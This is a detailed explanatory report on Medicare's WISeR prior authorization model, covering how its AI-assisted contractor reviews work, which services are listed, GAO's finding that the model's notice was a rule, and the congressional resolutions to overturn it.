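# The Democratic effort to overturn Medicare's WISeR prior authorization model

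## Traditional Medicare, prior authorization and the dispute in brief

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, is a six-year test in Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for people 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Since January 1, 2026, private companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) have reviewed selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington before Medicare pays for them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that runs Medicare, wants to learn whether these reviews can cut spending on care that does patients little good.

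On May 19, 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions in both chambers to overturn the WISeR model (U.S. Senate, *S. J. Res. 192*, 2026; LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon led the effort in the Senate, and Representatives Greg Landsman of Ohio and Suzan DelBene of Washington introduced the House version, according to the sponsors' press release (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Senate Democrats Take Action to Roll Back Trump AI Care Denial*). On July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a second resolution with the same title, which Wyden had introduced on June 24 (Legilist, *SJRES 198*, 2026). *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) described the vote as along party lines.

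The model is still running. Hanson reported in Newsweek in November 2026 (*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*) that Congress had passed a stopgap spending law that left it in place. That law expires on December 11, so the next spending bill gives opponents another chance to stop the model.

Both sides say they want Medicare to stop paying for waste. In the July debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Wyden told the Senate that the administration had empowered "unaccountable AI companies" to delay and deny care. Mike Crapo of Idaho, the Republican who chairs the Finance Committee, replied that the model covers a limited set of nonemergency services with a documented history of abuse and overuse, and that board-certified clinicians make the final decision when a problem arises. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a similar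 split outside Congress. Federal health officials said advance review can help reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

Much of this argument depends on four questions of fact: whether the reviews delay care, whether they stop needed care as well as wasteful care, whether the companies' pay encourages denials, and whether the software or a clinician decides.

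### How traditional Medicare pays for care

In traditional Medicare, which CMS calls Original Medicare or fee-for-service Medicare, the government pays for each service directly. Part A helps cover care in hospitals and skilled nursing facilities, hospice care and some home health care. Part B helps cover doctors' services, outpatient care, medical equipment and many preventive services. The main alternative is Medicare Advantage, or Part C, in which private insurers run the plans. WISeR applies only to traditional Medicare.

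Doctors, hospitals and suppliers send their claims to Medicare Administrative Contractors, private health insurers that each process and pay claims for CMS in a particular region. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency that works for Congress, described this system in a legal decision on the model, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026). The Medicare Administrative Contractors are separate from the WISeR contractors, the technology companies that CMS brought in to carry out the new reviews.

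Providers usually treat patients first and send the claim afterwards. They are paid for each service, and CMS argues on its page about the model that paying by volume may encourage tests and treatments that patients do not need. Crapo made the same point in the Senate. This is the main reason for wanting some kind of check in traditional Medicare, whether or not WISeR is a good one.

Medicare's existing standard for coverage comes from the Social Security Act, which generally bars payment for services that are not "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". That phrase is too general to settle whether a given patient qualifies for a given operation, so many services also have a more detailed coverage determination. CMS issues national determinations, and the companies that administer claims issue local ones for their own regions. These documents describe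 the evidence-based requirements that a service, procedure or device must meet and the limits on what Medicare will cover. Where no national determination exists, the written conditions for the same procedure can differ by region.

"Medically necessary" therefore has a narrower meaning in a payment decision than in a doctor's office. A doctor may believe that an injection will help, but Medicare may still refuse to pay because the patient does not meet the conditions in the coverage determination. It may also refuse because the records do not show that the patient meets them, even if the patient does. A denial can mean that the treatment was useless, that it was useful but fell outside the rules, or that the records were incomplete. People on both sides of the WISeR dispute cite denials as evidence, but a count of denials does not distinguish between these cases.

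CMS has said that the model leaves the coverage rules as they were. It chose services that already had public coverage criteria, and the WISeR contractors are supposed to apply those criteria. The model changes when and how often claims are checked against them. Before 2026, the claims administrators could request and examine a patient's records before paying, but they seldom did. GAO found in 2016 that less than one percent of claims were reviewed manually, whether before or after payment. Doctors in traditional Medicare could work under detailed coverage rules for years and rarely have to prove that they had followed them, which is no longer true for the services on the WISeR list in the six states.

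### Prior authorization before 2026

Prior authorization is a requirement to ask whether the insurer will cover a service before the patient receives it. It has been part of American health care for more than 50 years, according to *WISeR Act*, an article from the Society of General Internal Medicine, a doctors' organization. Insurers rely on it to hold down costs, since refusing a doubtful procedure in advance is simpler than recovering the money later. Doctors and patients know it as a slow process, and the danger for patients is that it will delay or prevent a needed treatment.

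Medicare Advantage plans use prior authorization heavily. Wyden told the Senate that their insurers had denied more than 4 million requests in 2024, that patients or doctors had appealed only one denial in ten, and that eight in ten of those appeals had succeeded. On those figures, appeals reversed more than 300,000 denials. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than eight in ten, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, some patients with equally good cases presumably never appealed.

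Traditional Medicare historically used prior authorization "very sparingly", as Yaver (2026) wrote in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, a critical essay on the model. For some people, that was a reason to choose the program. Hanson lists certain hospital outpatient procedures, including implanted spinal stimulators, and recurring ambulance rides among the services that did require it. For these services, the provider sent a request with supporting documents to the claims administrator. The administrator compared the request with Medicare's requirements, including any coverage determinations, and issued either a provisional affirmation, meaning the service appeared to qualify, or a non-affirmation.

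Traditional Medicare required prior authorization in a few cases before WISeR. Senator Patty Murray of Washington told the Senate on July 16 that the pilot "uses AI to require prior authorization in traditional Medicare for the first time ever". This is wrong if she meant that traditional Medicare had never required prior authorization, but the older cases do not contradict her if she meant only that AI had not been used for it before. Later in the speech she said, accurately, that traditional Medicare "rarely requires" it. When CMS announced WISeR, it promised a faster procedure than traditional Medicare's existing ones. The older requirements also overlap with WISeR, whose list includes electrical nerve stimulators, the family of devices to which spinal stimulators belong.

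WISeR did change how reviews work, and Murray also criticized its use of AI and the way its contractors are paid. Under the older requirements, the claims administrator reviewed the request, and CMS pays those companies based on what their reviews cost. A WISeR contractor instead receives a share of averted spending, the money Medicare did not pay because a request the contractor reviewed did not lead to a paid claim. CMS also invited the contractors to use AI and machine learning in their reviews. The new list of procedures is long for traditional Medicare, with more than a dozen by Hanson's count. Providers may choose not to request authorization in advance, but the WISeR contractor then examines the patient's records after the service and before Medicare pays.

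### The Innovation Center and the June 2025 announcement

CMS started the test without new legislation by relying on section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which Congress added in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. The section established the CMS Innovation Center to try out new ways of paying for and delivering care. It allows the secretary of HHS to test models meant to reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care, and to waive certain statutory requirements where necessary for a test.

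Both powers matter for WISeR. In the notice that set up the model, CMS waived provisions that could be read as limiting its ability to conduct prior authorization or restricting which organizations may conduct it. Without the second waiver, critics could have argued that technology companies had no authority to make these determinations. The waivers apply only as far as the test requires, and they did not settle whether CMS should have sent the notice to Congress first. GAO concluded in May 2026 that it should have, which made the Democratic resolutions possible.

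CMS describes WISeR as the first Innovation Center model in which technology companies are the only participants, meaning the parties that applied to join. The model also covers the doctors and hospitals whose requests those companies review, even though they did not volunteer. For example, a surgeon in Ohio comes under the model by performing one of the listed procedures on a patient in traditional Medicare.

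The agency announced the model on June 27, 2025. In the press release, CMS (2025) said that waste accounts for up to 25 percent of all US health care spending, public and private. It also cited an estimate by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. The Medicare figure is more relevant, but it does not show how much reviewing the services on the WISeR list would save. CMS gave three examples of those services: skin and tissue substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds; electrical nerve stimulator implants; and knee arthroscopy, a form of keyhole surgery, for osteoarthritis. It excluded emergency services, services that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients, and any service for which a long review delay would put patients at substantial risk.

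On the Monday of that same week, HHS and CMS had celebrated a pledge by major private insurers to cut back prior authorization. Fierce Healthcare's *New CMMI model injects 'enhanced technologies' in Medicare prior authorization* pointed out that the model, by contrast, added a new process to traditional Medicare. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *CMMI ushers in new era with WISeR model*, noted that prior authorization was facing growing scrutiny just as CMS expanded it, and Yaver called the sequence ironic. But CMS said that WISeR built on the changes it had announced on Monday.

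The agency presented both moves as ways to repair a slow and frustrating procedure. Its position has some merit, since a government can consistently hold that private insurers require approval too often and traditional Medicare too seldom. But a faster procedure helps only patients who would otherwise have faced a slower one. Most patients in traditional Medicare who needed a service on the new list had previously faced no advance review, so even a quick decision is an added step for them.

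CMS published the formal notice on July 1, 2025, six months before the reviews began. It plans to run the test through 2031, in two three-year agreement periods. According to Hanson, CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services during that time.

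## How a request is reviewed under WISeR

For example, a man in Ohio with traditional Medicare might have a slipped disc that sends pain down one leg. His doctor wants to give him an epidural steroid injection, which delivers an anti-inflammatory drug into the space around the spinal nerves. Before 2026, she would normally have given the injection and then billed Medicare. Under WISeR, she chooses whether the contractor reviews the injection before or after she gives it.

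CMS's formal notice for the model, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), describes three routes to review. The doctor can send a prior authorization request to the WISeR contractor for her state, which in Ohio is Innovaccer. She can instead send the request to the claims administrator, CGS, which forwards it to Innovaccer. Or she can treat the patient first and submit the claim, and Innovaccer then reviews the records before CGS pays.

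In its request for applications, the document that invited companies to join, CMS made prior authorization requests optional for doctors and other providers. Providers cannot opt out of the review itself, but their choice determines whether they learn of a refusal before or after doing the work. Press accounts tend to obscure this choice. Hanson wrote that patients in the six states "need advance approval", and Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, called the prior authorization mandatory.

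### What the records have to show

The doctor needs much the same records on every route. The requirements appear in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025), a manual that the agency first issued in October 2025 and has revised several times. In the March 2026 version, the records for an epidural steroid injection must include:

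- an examination and imaging that point to a recognized cause, such as a disc pressing on a nerve root
- a score on a pain or function scale, with symptoms severe enough to affect the patient's life
- at least four weeks of pain, and four weeks of noninvasive treatment that failed or that the patient could not tolerate (pain from shingles is exempt from the wait)
- a plan for no more than four sessions in that region of the spine over 12 months
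- participation in a rehabilitation or home exercise program

For a repeat injection, the records must normally show that the previous one improved pain or function by at least 50 percent for at least three months, measured on the same scale. If the doctor wrote only "much better", the contractor has no score to compare, even if the injection worked well.

CMS maintains that providers already had to keep all this information for Medicare, but the details do change. The American College of Radiology told its members in *Peripheral Nerve Coverage Policies* that version 6.0 of the guide changed the documentation requirements for these injections.

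### A request to the contractor

A doctor who sends a request directly to Innovaccer can use its web portal, fax, mail or Medicare's electronic document system. The company first checks basic details, such as the patient's Medicare number and whether the service is on the list. It can dismiss a request if details are missing or invalid, or if it duplicates one still under review. A dismissal involves no medical judgment, and the doctor can correct the error and send the request again.

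Innovaccer should then decide within three calendar days of receiving the request. In its manual for contractors, the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), CMS says it expects them to "typically" meet this limit. But in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS treats the 72-hour turnaround as a requirement and promises corrective action against contractors that miss it.

The doctor can ask for an expedited decision if waiting could seriously jeopardize the patient's life, health or ability to regain maximum function. The contractor consults a clinician about whether the risk is real. If the contractor agrees that it is, it must answer within two days. Otherwise, the ordinary three-day limit applies. CMS expects expedited requests to be rare.

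An approval, called a provisional affirmation, lasts 120 days. The doctor gives the injection within that time and puts a tracking number from the decision on the claim. Medicare can still refuse to pay if the claim fails a technical requirement, or if new information emerges that would have led to a refusal of the request. CMS offers these claims some protection from later audits, though reviewers may still look into possible fraud or unusual billing.

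Since April 2026, contractors have been able to approve part of a request. Before then, if a doctor requested several services together and one didn't pass review, the contractor rejected the whole request.

### Resubmission, the peer-to-peer call and appeal

A clinician has to review the request before Innovaccer can issue a non-affirmation. The company then sends the decision to the doctor, with a copy to the patient. It must explain in detail what was missing or did not meet the rules and identify clinically appropriate alternatives.

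A contractor may refuse a request because the paperwork is incomplete. One of the standard explanations in CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) is "insufficient radiologic documentation" of a patient's knee condition. CMS also lets contractors refuse a request because of technical errors.

The doctor can resubmit the request as many times as she likes, with corrections or new records, and the three-day limit applies each time. A resubmission must carry the tracking number of the original request, which the claims administrator may need 24 to 36 hours to generate. If the refusal arrives before the number does, the doctor has to wait for the number before resubmitting.

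When she resubmits, she can also ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. She has no right to this call before the first refusal. The contractor must try to fit the call into her schedule. The call should produce a decision, but if circumstances prevent that, the contractor has another 24 hours to give one. The reviewer is supposed to rely mainly on Medicare's coverage determination and may consult specialty societies' guidelines if something remains unclear. A general argument that the injection is good medicine may therefore not be enough.

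A formal appeal is harder to get, because Medicare's appeal rights apply to denied claims and at this stage there is no claim. The doctor must first give the patient an Advance Beneficiary Notice, a written warning that Medicare will probably not pay and that the patient may have to. The doctor then has to give the injection, bill for it and wait for CGS to deny payment, which it will do because a non-affirmation is on file. CGS also performs the first review of the appeal.

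WISeR preserves Medicare's appeal rights, as CMS says, but a patient who cannot risk being billed, and whose doctor will not risk going unpaid, has no practical way to use them. Such a patient can contest the decision only by resubmitting the request. If a patient has a second insurer, the patient or doctor can also send that insurer the denied claim.

### A request through the claims administrator

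The doctor's office may prefer to send the request to CGS, which it already deals with for other Medicare business. CGS forwards the request to Innovaccer within one calendar day, "or as soon as practicable", and Innovaccer decides it under the same rules. An approval or refusal has the same consequences as before.

This route can take longer. The 72-hour limit applies only to the contractor, and CMS warns that the claims administrator may need more time to forward the request and return the answer. A patient could wait four days or more even if the contractor meets its deadline. At the start of the year, CMS also told providers to use this route if their contractor's portal was not yet open.

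### Treatment first, review afterwards

The doctor can also give the injection without requesting prior authorization. When her claim arrives, CGS suspends it and sends it to Innovaccer, which asks her for the medical records. She has 45 days to supply them. If the injection took place in a hospital outpatient department or a surgery center, Innovaccer asks the facility for the records instead. Innovaccer must decide within three days of receiving all the records, and CGS pays or denies the claim accordingly. If no records arrive within the 45 days, CGS denies the claim.

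If the provider treats first, the patient does not wait for the injection, but payment may take nearly seven weeks from the request for records, even if everyone meets the deadlines. A denial also applies to related bills, including those for anesthesia, the facility and any implanted device. Treating first is therefore less financially risky for an injection than for an implanted nerve stimulator.

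The doctor can appeal a denial without any further step because a denied claim already exists. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, a page from CGS, the claims administrator in Ohio, points to guidance on whether to seek a redetermination (the first level of appeal) or a reopening of the medical review.

If a doctor's request is refused (a "non-affirmation"), the claims administrator denies the claim without sending it for pre-payment review. The doctor has to resubmit the request and get it approved first.

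### Exemptions for providers with good records

CMS plans to exempt providers who have shown they follow the coverage rules, a practice known as gold carding. To qualify, a provider must submit at least ten prior authorization requests during an assessment period of no more than a year, and the contractor must affirm at least 90 percent of them. Requests for different WISeR services are counted together. A contractor can lower but not raise the 90 percent threshold.

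An exempt provider skips both prior authorization and pre-payment review for at least a year. The contractor can still request records up to ten times a year to check the provider's claims. If the contractor finds a claim that does not meet the rules, the claims administrator takes back the payment. A provider who performs badly can lose the exemption.

CMS set out the timetable for exemptions in the May 2026 version of its guide for contractors. The contractors had to publish their criteria by April 1 and notify the first exempt providers by June 1, so that the exemptions could begin in July. More providers would then become exempt each quarter. It is unclear whether the first exemptions began on schedule.

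Gold carding will probably help busy specialists more than small practices, some of which will never reach ten requests in a year. It also gives doctors a reason to ask in advance, because only prior authorization requests count toward the ten needed for an exemption. A doctor who always treats first cannot qualify, even if her claims are sound.

### Which services are on the list

As of March 2026, CMS applied the reviews to 13 services. Each has one or more billing codes, the standard numbers providers use to identify procedures on claims.

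| Service | Billing codes |
| --- | --- |
| Keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis | 1 |
| Destruction of part of the trigeminal nerve to relieve facial pain | 2 |
| Vagus nerve stimulators for epilepsy or, within approved trials, depression | 1 |
| Phrenic nerve stimulators for breathing disorders | 2 |
| Spinal cord stimulators placed by open surgery for chronic pain | 1 |
| Slings and other devices for stress incontinence | 5 |
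| Sacral nerve stimulators for other bladder problems | 2 |
| Penile implants for impotence | 3 |
| Vertebral augmentation, which treats spinal compression fractures | 6 |
| Epidural steroid injections for pain | 6 |
| One type of fusion surgery in the neck | 1 |
| Hypoglossal nerve stimulators for sleep apnea | 3 |
| Skin substitutes for diabetic foot ulcers and venous leg ulcers | 8 |

The codes add up to 41, which is why Levin-Scherz wrote of 41 services. Other totals come from earlier versions of the list. CMS announced 15 services in July 2025, or 17 if the skin substitute heading and the two entries under it are counted separately. Before the reviews began, the agency postponed two services. It postponed deep brain stimulation because Medicare paid for the first stage only as inpatient care. It also postponed a minimally invasive operation for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal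 canal, because Medicare covers the operation only in connection with clinical studies, and CMS decided that this made the reviews difficult to run.

The spinal operation came off the list in December 2025, apparently some weeks after deep brain stimulation did, so a count of 14 probably dates from the time in between. The March 2026 list has 13 items, but only 12 apply in Arizona and Washington because their region has no active local coverage determination for skin substitutes. Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, leaves skin substitutes off its own list.

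The model is somewhat narrower than the names of its services suggest. CMS left out spinal cord stimulators that doctors insert through the skin, along with two codes for neck fusion, because they already needed prior authorization and would have been reviewed twice. Other common treatments for back pain are also outside the model. CGS, the Ohio claims administrator, told providers in its *WISeR Model Q&As* that epidural steroid injections are the only pain injections on the list.

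### What CMS excluded as urgent or risky to delay

When CMS chose the services subject to review, it left out those it judged too dangerous to delay, so exclusion depends on the type of service, not the individual patient. If one of the 13 listed services becomes urgent for a patient, the doctor can request an expedited review or treat first and go through review afterwards.

WISeR covers care in hospital outpatient departments, surgery centers, doctors' offices and patients' homes. CGS confirmed that the model does not apply to listed procedures performed on inpatients, even if Medicare would also have covered them as outpatient care. The inpatient exemption matters for neck fusion, which surgeons sometimes perform for unstable fractures or spinal infections. Emergency department claims are also exempt if the provider marks them correctly, but the claims administrator can still review them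 in the ordinary way.

### The contractors and the model's possible growth

CMS announced the six contractors in November 2025 and assigned one to each state. All had experience managing prior authorization for other insurers.

| State | WISeR contractor | Claims administrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | Zyter | Noridian |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | Novitas |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | CGS |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Novitas |
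| Texas | Cohere Health | Novitas |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Noridian |

The agency chose the states partly because they had enough claims to measure an effect and were in claims regions that also included states outside the model, which it could use for comparison.

The contractors accepted their first requests on January 5, 2026, for services from January 15 onward. The first agreement period runs until the end of 2028, and the second covers 2029 through 2031.

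CMS reserved the power to add services in future years and has said it will reconsider the two postponed procedures. It could also expand the reviews for services already on the list. For some implanted stimulators, for example, the reviews now apply only to the permanent device and not to the trial that comes first, which CMS describes as an initial limit.

CMS has been less specific about new regions. It mentioned only additional services in the formal notice, but in its FAQ it described the six states as the locations for the "initial performance year", which leaves room for others later.

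## Why the GAO found that WISeR is a rule

CMS set up WISeR with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and never formally sent it to Congress. On December 18, 2025, two weeks before the model began, Senators Wyden, Murray, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York asked GAO whether the notice counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law. If it did, Democrats could force a Senate vote on canceling the notice, even though Republicans controlled the chamber.

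The senators argued that WISeR introduced new policies and fundamentally changed procedures in traditional Medicare, according to the Senate Finance Committee's background paper for the later resolutions, *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026). They asked GAO to hurry because the model was about to start. GAO's reply on January 15 gave it 120 days to decide. It issued its decision on May 12, four months after the WISeR contractors began taking requests.

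### What the Congressional Review Act requires

Before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send a copy of it, a short description and the proposed effective date to both chambers of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO (U.S. Code, section 801). In practice, agencies fill in a two-page form, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Congressional Review Act* (2024).

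Congress can then cancel the rule with a joint resolution of disapproval. A member has to introduce the resolution within 60 days after Congress receives the rule, not counting days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days. The Act prescribes the resolution's wording, so the titles of the WISeR resolutions refer to "the rule submitted by" CMS, although CMS never submitted one.

The U.S. Code's *Congressional disapproval procedure*, section 802, gives a Senate minority an unusual power to bring a disapproval resolution to a vote. If a committee has not acted on the resolution after 20 calendar days, 30 senators can sign a petition to remove it from the committee. A senator can then move that the Senate consider it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2020) explains that opponents cannot filibuster, which means blocking a vote by prolonging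 debate. Debate on the resolution lasts at most ten hours, senators cannot amend it, and a simple majority can pass it. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster.

These procedures apply almost entirely to the Senate, and the Act gives House members no similar way to force a vote. A resolution takes effect only if both chambers pass it and either the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. For WISeR, President Trump would have had to decide whether to cancel his own administration's program.

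If a resolution becomes law, the rule ends and is treated as if it had never taken effect. The Congressional Research Service expects this would usually restore the situation that existed before the rule. But the Act has no provision for individual cases, such as a claim that Medicare denied while WISeR was running.

The agency also may not issue a new rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress later authorizes it. The Act does not define that phrase. A successful resolution would clearly have stopped CMS from reissuing WISeR unchanged. It is less clear whether CMS could have issued a version that had the claims administrators do the reviews or one that paid the contractors a flat fee.

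### How a GAO decision starts the clock

All these deadlines depend on when Congress receives the rule. Read literally, the Act would let an agency avoid the special procedures by not submitting the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies generally submit the rules they make after inviting public comment, but they are much less consistent about submitting guidance documents and other informal statements.

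Congress has a way around this problem. A member asks GAO whether an agency's action is a rule. If GAO concludes that it is, a senator has the opinion printed in the Congressional Record, and the Senate treats the printing date as the date of submission. The Act does not mention this procedure, but the Senate has used it for years. In March 2023, for example, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, had a GAO opinion printed. Congress first overturned a rule this way in 2018, when it canceled a bulletin on auto lending that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued five years earlier.

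Wyden had the WISeR decision printed in the Congressional Record on May 14, two days after GAO issued it. The Senate voted on July 16, after the deadline that some accounts had wrongly reported. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) gave the deadline as July 11, 60 calendar days after GAO's decision. Fierce Healthcare's *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS' WISeR AI prior auth* likewise reported that the decision gave legislators 60 days to force a vote.

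The vote was in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* describes the Senate's limit as 60 days of session, meaning days on which the Senate meets. The count began with the printing on May 14, and there were only 46 weekdays from then through July 16, so the Senate could not have reached 60 session days without meeting on most weekends. The resolution also met the separate deadline for introduction, since Wyden introduced it on June 24, 41 days after the printing.

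During the 60 session days, a senator can move to take up a resolution even if the Senate has already rejected the same motion. The July defeat therefore did not by itself prevent another attempt under the special procedure.

### Whether the notice meets the definition

GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (B-337994, 2026) begins with the Congressional Review Act's definition of a rule, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules. A rule is an agency statement with future effect that is meant to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, or that describes the agency's organization, procedures or practices.

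GAO found that the notice met every part of this definition:

- It was an official statement, since the CMS administrator approved it and the agency published it.
- It had future effect, since CMS issued it in July 2025 for reviews starting in January 2026.
- It put new policy in place by requiring reviews, giving them to technology companies and setting out a new way to pay those companies.
- It carried out section 1115A of the Social Security Act, the legal basis for the model.
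- It described new procedures for submitting and processing claims.

HHS replied that the notice was guidance, and that the Congressional Review Act does not cover guidance. GAO had rejected the same argument from HHS in 2012, about a memorandum telling states how to obtain waivers to test employment policies in the federal welfare program. HHS called the memorandum non-binding guidance, but GAO concluded that it was a rule because the Act's definition of a rule includes documents that implement or interpret law or policy. GAO also cited statements from the Act's legislative history that listed guidance documents among the rules it covers.

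After the 2012 decision, the House voted 250 to 164 to disapprove the memorandum, but the Senate took no further action, so the decision did not lead to a repeal. Senator Schiff's office recorded this in *GAO CRA Opinions and Related Action on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2025).

HHS's argument seems weaker for WISeR than it was for the welfare memorandum. States that did not want a waiver could ignore the memorandum, but a doctor who performs a service on the WISeR list without following the new procedure will not be paid for it.

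HHS also told GAO that it had informally notified some congressional offices and committees about the notice. GAO answered, as it had in earlier cases, that informal notice does not satisfy the Act.

### The exceptions for individual cases and internal management

The Congressional Review Act excludes some actions that meet the definition of a rule. One exclusion covers rules of "particular applicability", which address specific people or companies and decide what they may do in their own circumstances. The approval of a particular drug is an example.

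GAO found that WISeR is not a rule for particular parties, even though it operates in only six states, because the notice applies to every provider of the listed services in those states. GAO had used the same reasoning for a plan to manage barred owls in parts of three states. It considered that plan a general rule because it covered anyone managing the owls there and did not single out particular landowners.

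The Act also excludes rules about an agency's management or personnel, such as rules on staff pay or leave. GAO found that this exclusion did not apply because the WISeR notice changes how CMS handles claims from doctors and hospitals, which are outside the agency.

### Whether WISeR substantially affects doctors and patients

The closest question was whether WISeR fell under the exception for rules of agency "organization, procedure, or practice". GAO agreed that the notice was a procedural rule, since it changed how providers submit claims and who reviews them. But the exception covers only procedural rules that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency.

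HHS had a reasonable case that the exception applied. It told GAO that WISeR does not change Medicare's rules on eligibility, coding, coverage or payment, and CMS's notice said that providers would supply the same information as before, only earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO had previously applied the exception to rules that changed the timing of submissions but not the criteria for judging them. WISeR might look like another such rule.

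GAO answered that a change in procedure can affect the outcome even when the criteria stay the same. It cited its 1999 decision on Environmental Protection Agency guidance about discrimination complaints over pollution permits. The guidance gave permit holders a new chance to rebut an initial finding against them, which could help them get a complaint dismissed. GAO also cited its August 2025 decision on an HHS policy statement that ended the department's general practice of inviting public comment on certain rules. The public lost an opportunity to give HHS information that might have changed its decisions.

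For WISeR, GAO relied on three changes that might affect whether Medicare pays a claim: different companies make the decisions, they use new technology, and CMS pays them in a new way.

#### The transfer of decisions

On the first change, GAO cited *National Association of Home Health Agencies v. Schweiker*, a 1982 case from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Certain home health agencies could send their Medicare claims either to the secretary of HHS or to an intermediary, a company working for the department. HHS then told them to send all their claims to intermediaries. The court held that this substantially affected the agencies because they lost their right to deal directly with the secretary. In a later case, the same court wrote that the crucial point in *Schweiker* was who had the authority to decide.

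GAO considered WISeR similar because it moves decisions from the claims administrators to the WISeR contractors, whose findings the claims administrators have to follow.

In *Schweiker*, the home health agencies lost direct access to the government, whereas WISeR transfers decisions from one group of private companies to another. Doctors can also still send their requests through the claims administrator. The case supports GAO's conclusion, but because of these differences it probably would not settle the question by itself.

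*Schweiker* also arose under a different law, the Administrative Procedure Act, which has its own exception for procedural rules. The court was deciding whether HHS should have invited public comment under that law. The same appeals court has since held that a rule can have a substantial effect and still count as procedural under the act, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The court has also considered whether a rule changes the standards for judging compliance or contains a "substantive value judgment". HHS might do better under those tests because WISeR keeps Medicare's coverage criteria.

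But Congress wrote the words "substantially affect" into the Congressional Review Act. Before the Act passed, Representative David McIntosh, one of its sponsors, said the exception should cover only rules with "a truly minor, incidental effect" on outsiders. WISeR's effect on providers is hard to describe that way, which favors GAO's reading. Still, GAO has never said how large an effect must be to count as substantial.

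#### The technology and the pay

In addition to the transfer of decisions, GAO cited the WISeR contractors' use of AI and their pay, which, unlike the claims administrators' pay, depends on averted spending.

Medicare has used performance-based pay before. Companies called Recovery Auditors receive a share of the overpayments they recover. The GAO distinguished them from the WISeR contractors because Recovery Auditors review claims only after Medicare has paid.

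GAO also considered warnings from medical organizations, explaining that the Act's legislative history supports considering the views of the people a rule affects. The American Medical Association had told CMS in July 2025 that outdated, incomplete or biased training data could lead to inappropriate denials. It had also warned that paying companies according to the volume of services denied could lead them to refuse necessary care. The American Hospital Association had also raised concerns.

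GAO concluded that the three changes together "could potentially affect" decisions on claims, and that this was enough to make the effect on providers and patients substantial. It did not find that any of the changes had already led to more denials. It acknowledged that the model's eventual effect was unclear and that CMS required licensed clinicians to make final decisions on non-affirmations.

The decision is cautious because an agency has to submit a rule before it takes effect, so the legal question is what the rule could do at that point, not what results it has months later. Opponents of WISeR can cite the decision to support their concern about the contractors' incentives, but not as evidence that those incentives have caused wrongful denials.

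#### Whether participation is voluntary

HHS also argued that its models are voluntary, so they affect the legal rights only of those who choose to take part. This is true of the technology companies, but GAO pointed out that providers in the six states can choose only between prior authorization and pre-payment review.

The notice mentioned possible exemptions for providers with good records but did not create them. When the reviews began, a doctor in one of the six states could avoid review only by no longer providing the listed services to patients in traditional Medicare. GAO's answer on this point is persuasive.

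### Whether WISeR is "functioning illegally"

GAO concluded that HHS should have submitted the notice before it took effect. The decision does not settle whether WISeR is good policy. According to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, the agency does not judge a rule's substance or quality, even when it reports to Congress on major rules, which are those with the largest economic effects.

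Some Democrats described the decision as a broader legal defeat for the model than it was. Senator Patty Murray's office, in *Murray, Cantwell Introduce Resolution To Overturn A.I.-Driven Program That's Overruling WA Doctors*, said GAO had "confirmed" that WISeR was "currently functioning illegally across 6 states". Senator Ruben Gallego's office repeated the claim. GAO did not use those words or decide whether the model could lawfully continue. Further down, Murray's press release described the decision more accurately, saying that WISeR was supposed to go to Congress and GAO before it could take effect.

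Murray nevertheless has a serious argument. The Act requires agencies to submit a rule before it can take effect, and HHS started the model without submitting the notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO's general counsel told a House subcommittee in 1998 that rules published in the Federal Register were not effective unless agencies had also filed them under the Act. If that is correct, the WISeR notice had no legal force when the reviews began.

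A court may have no power to rule on HHS's failure to submit the WISeR notice to Congress. Under section 805 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, no "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Congressional Review Act is subject to judicial review, and HHS's failure appears to be such an omission. If a doctor sued over a denied claim and relied only on this failure, a court would probably dismiss the argument without deciding whether WISeR was lawful. GAO did not order HHS to suspend the model either, and in practice Congress is left to enforce the Act.

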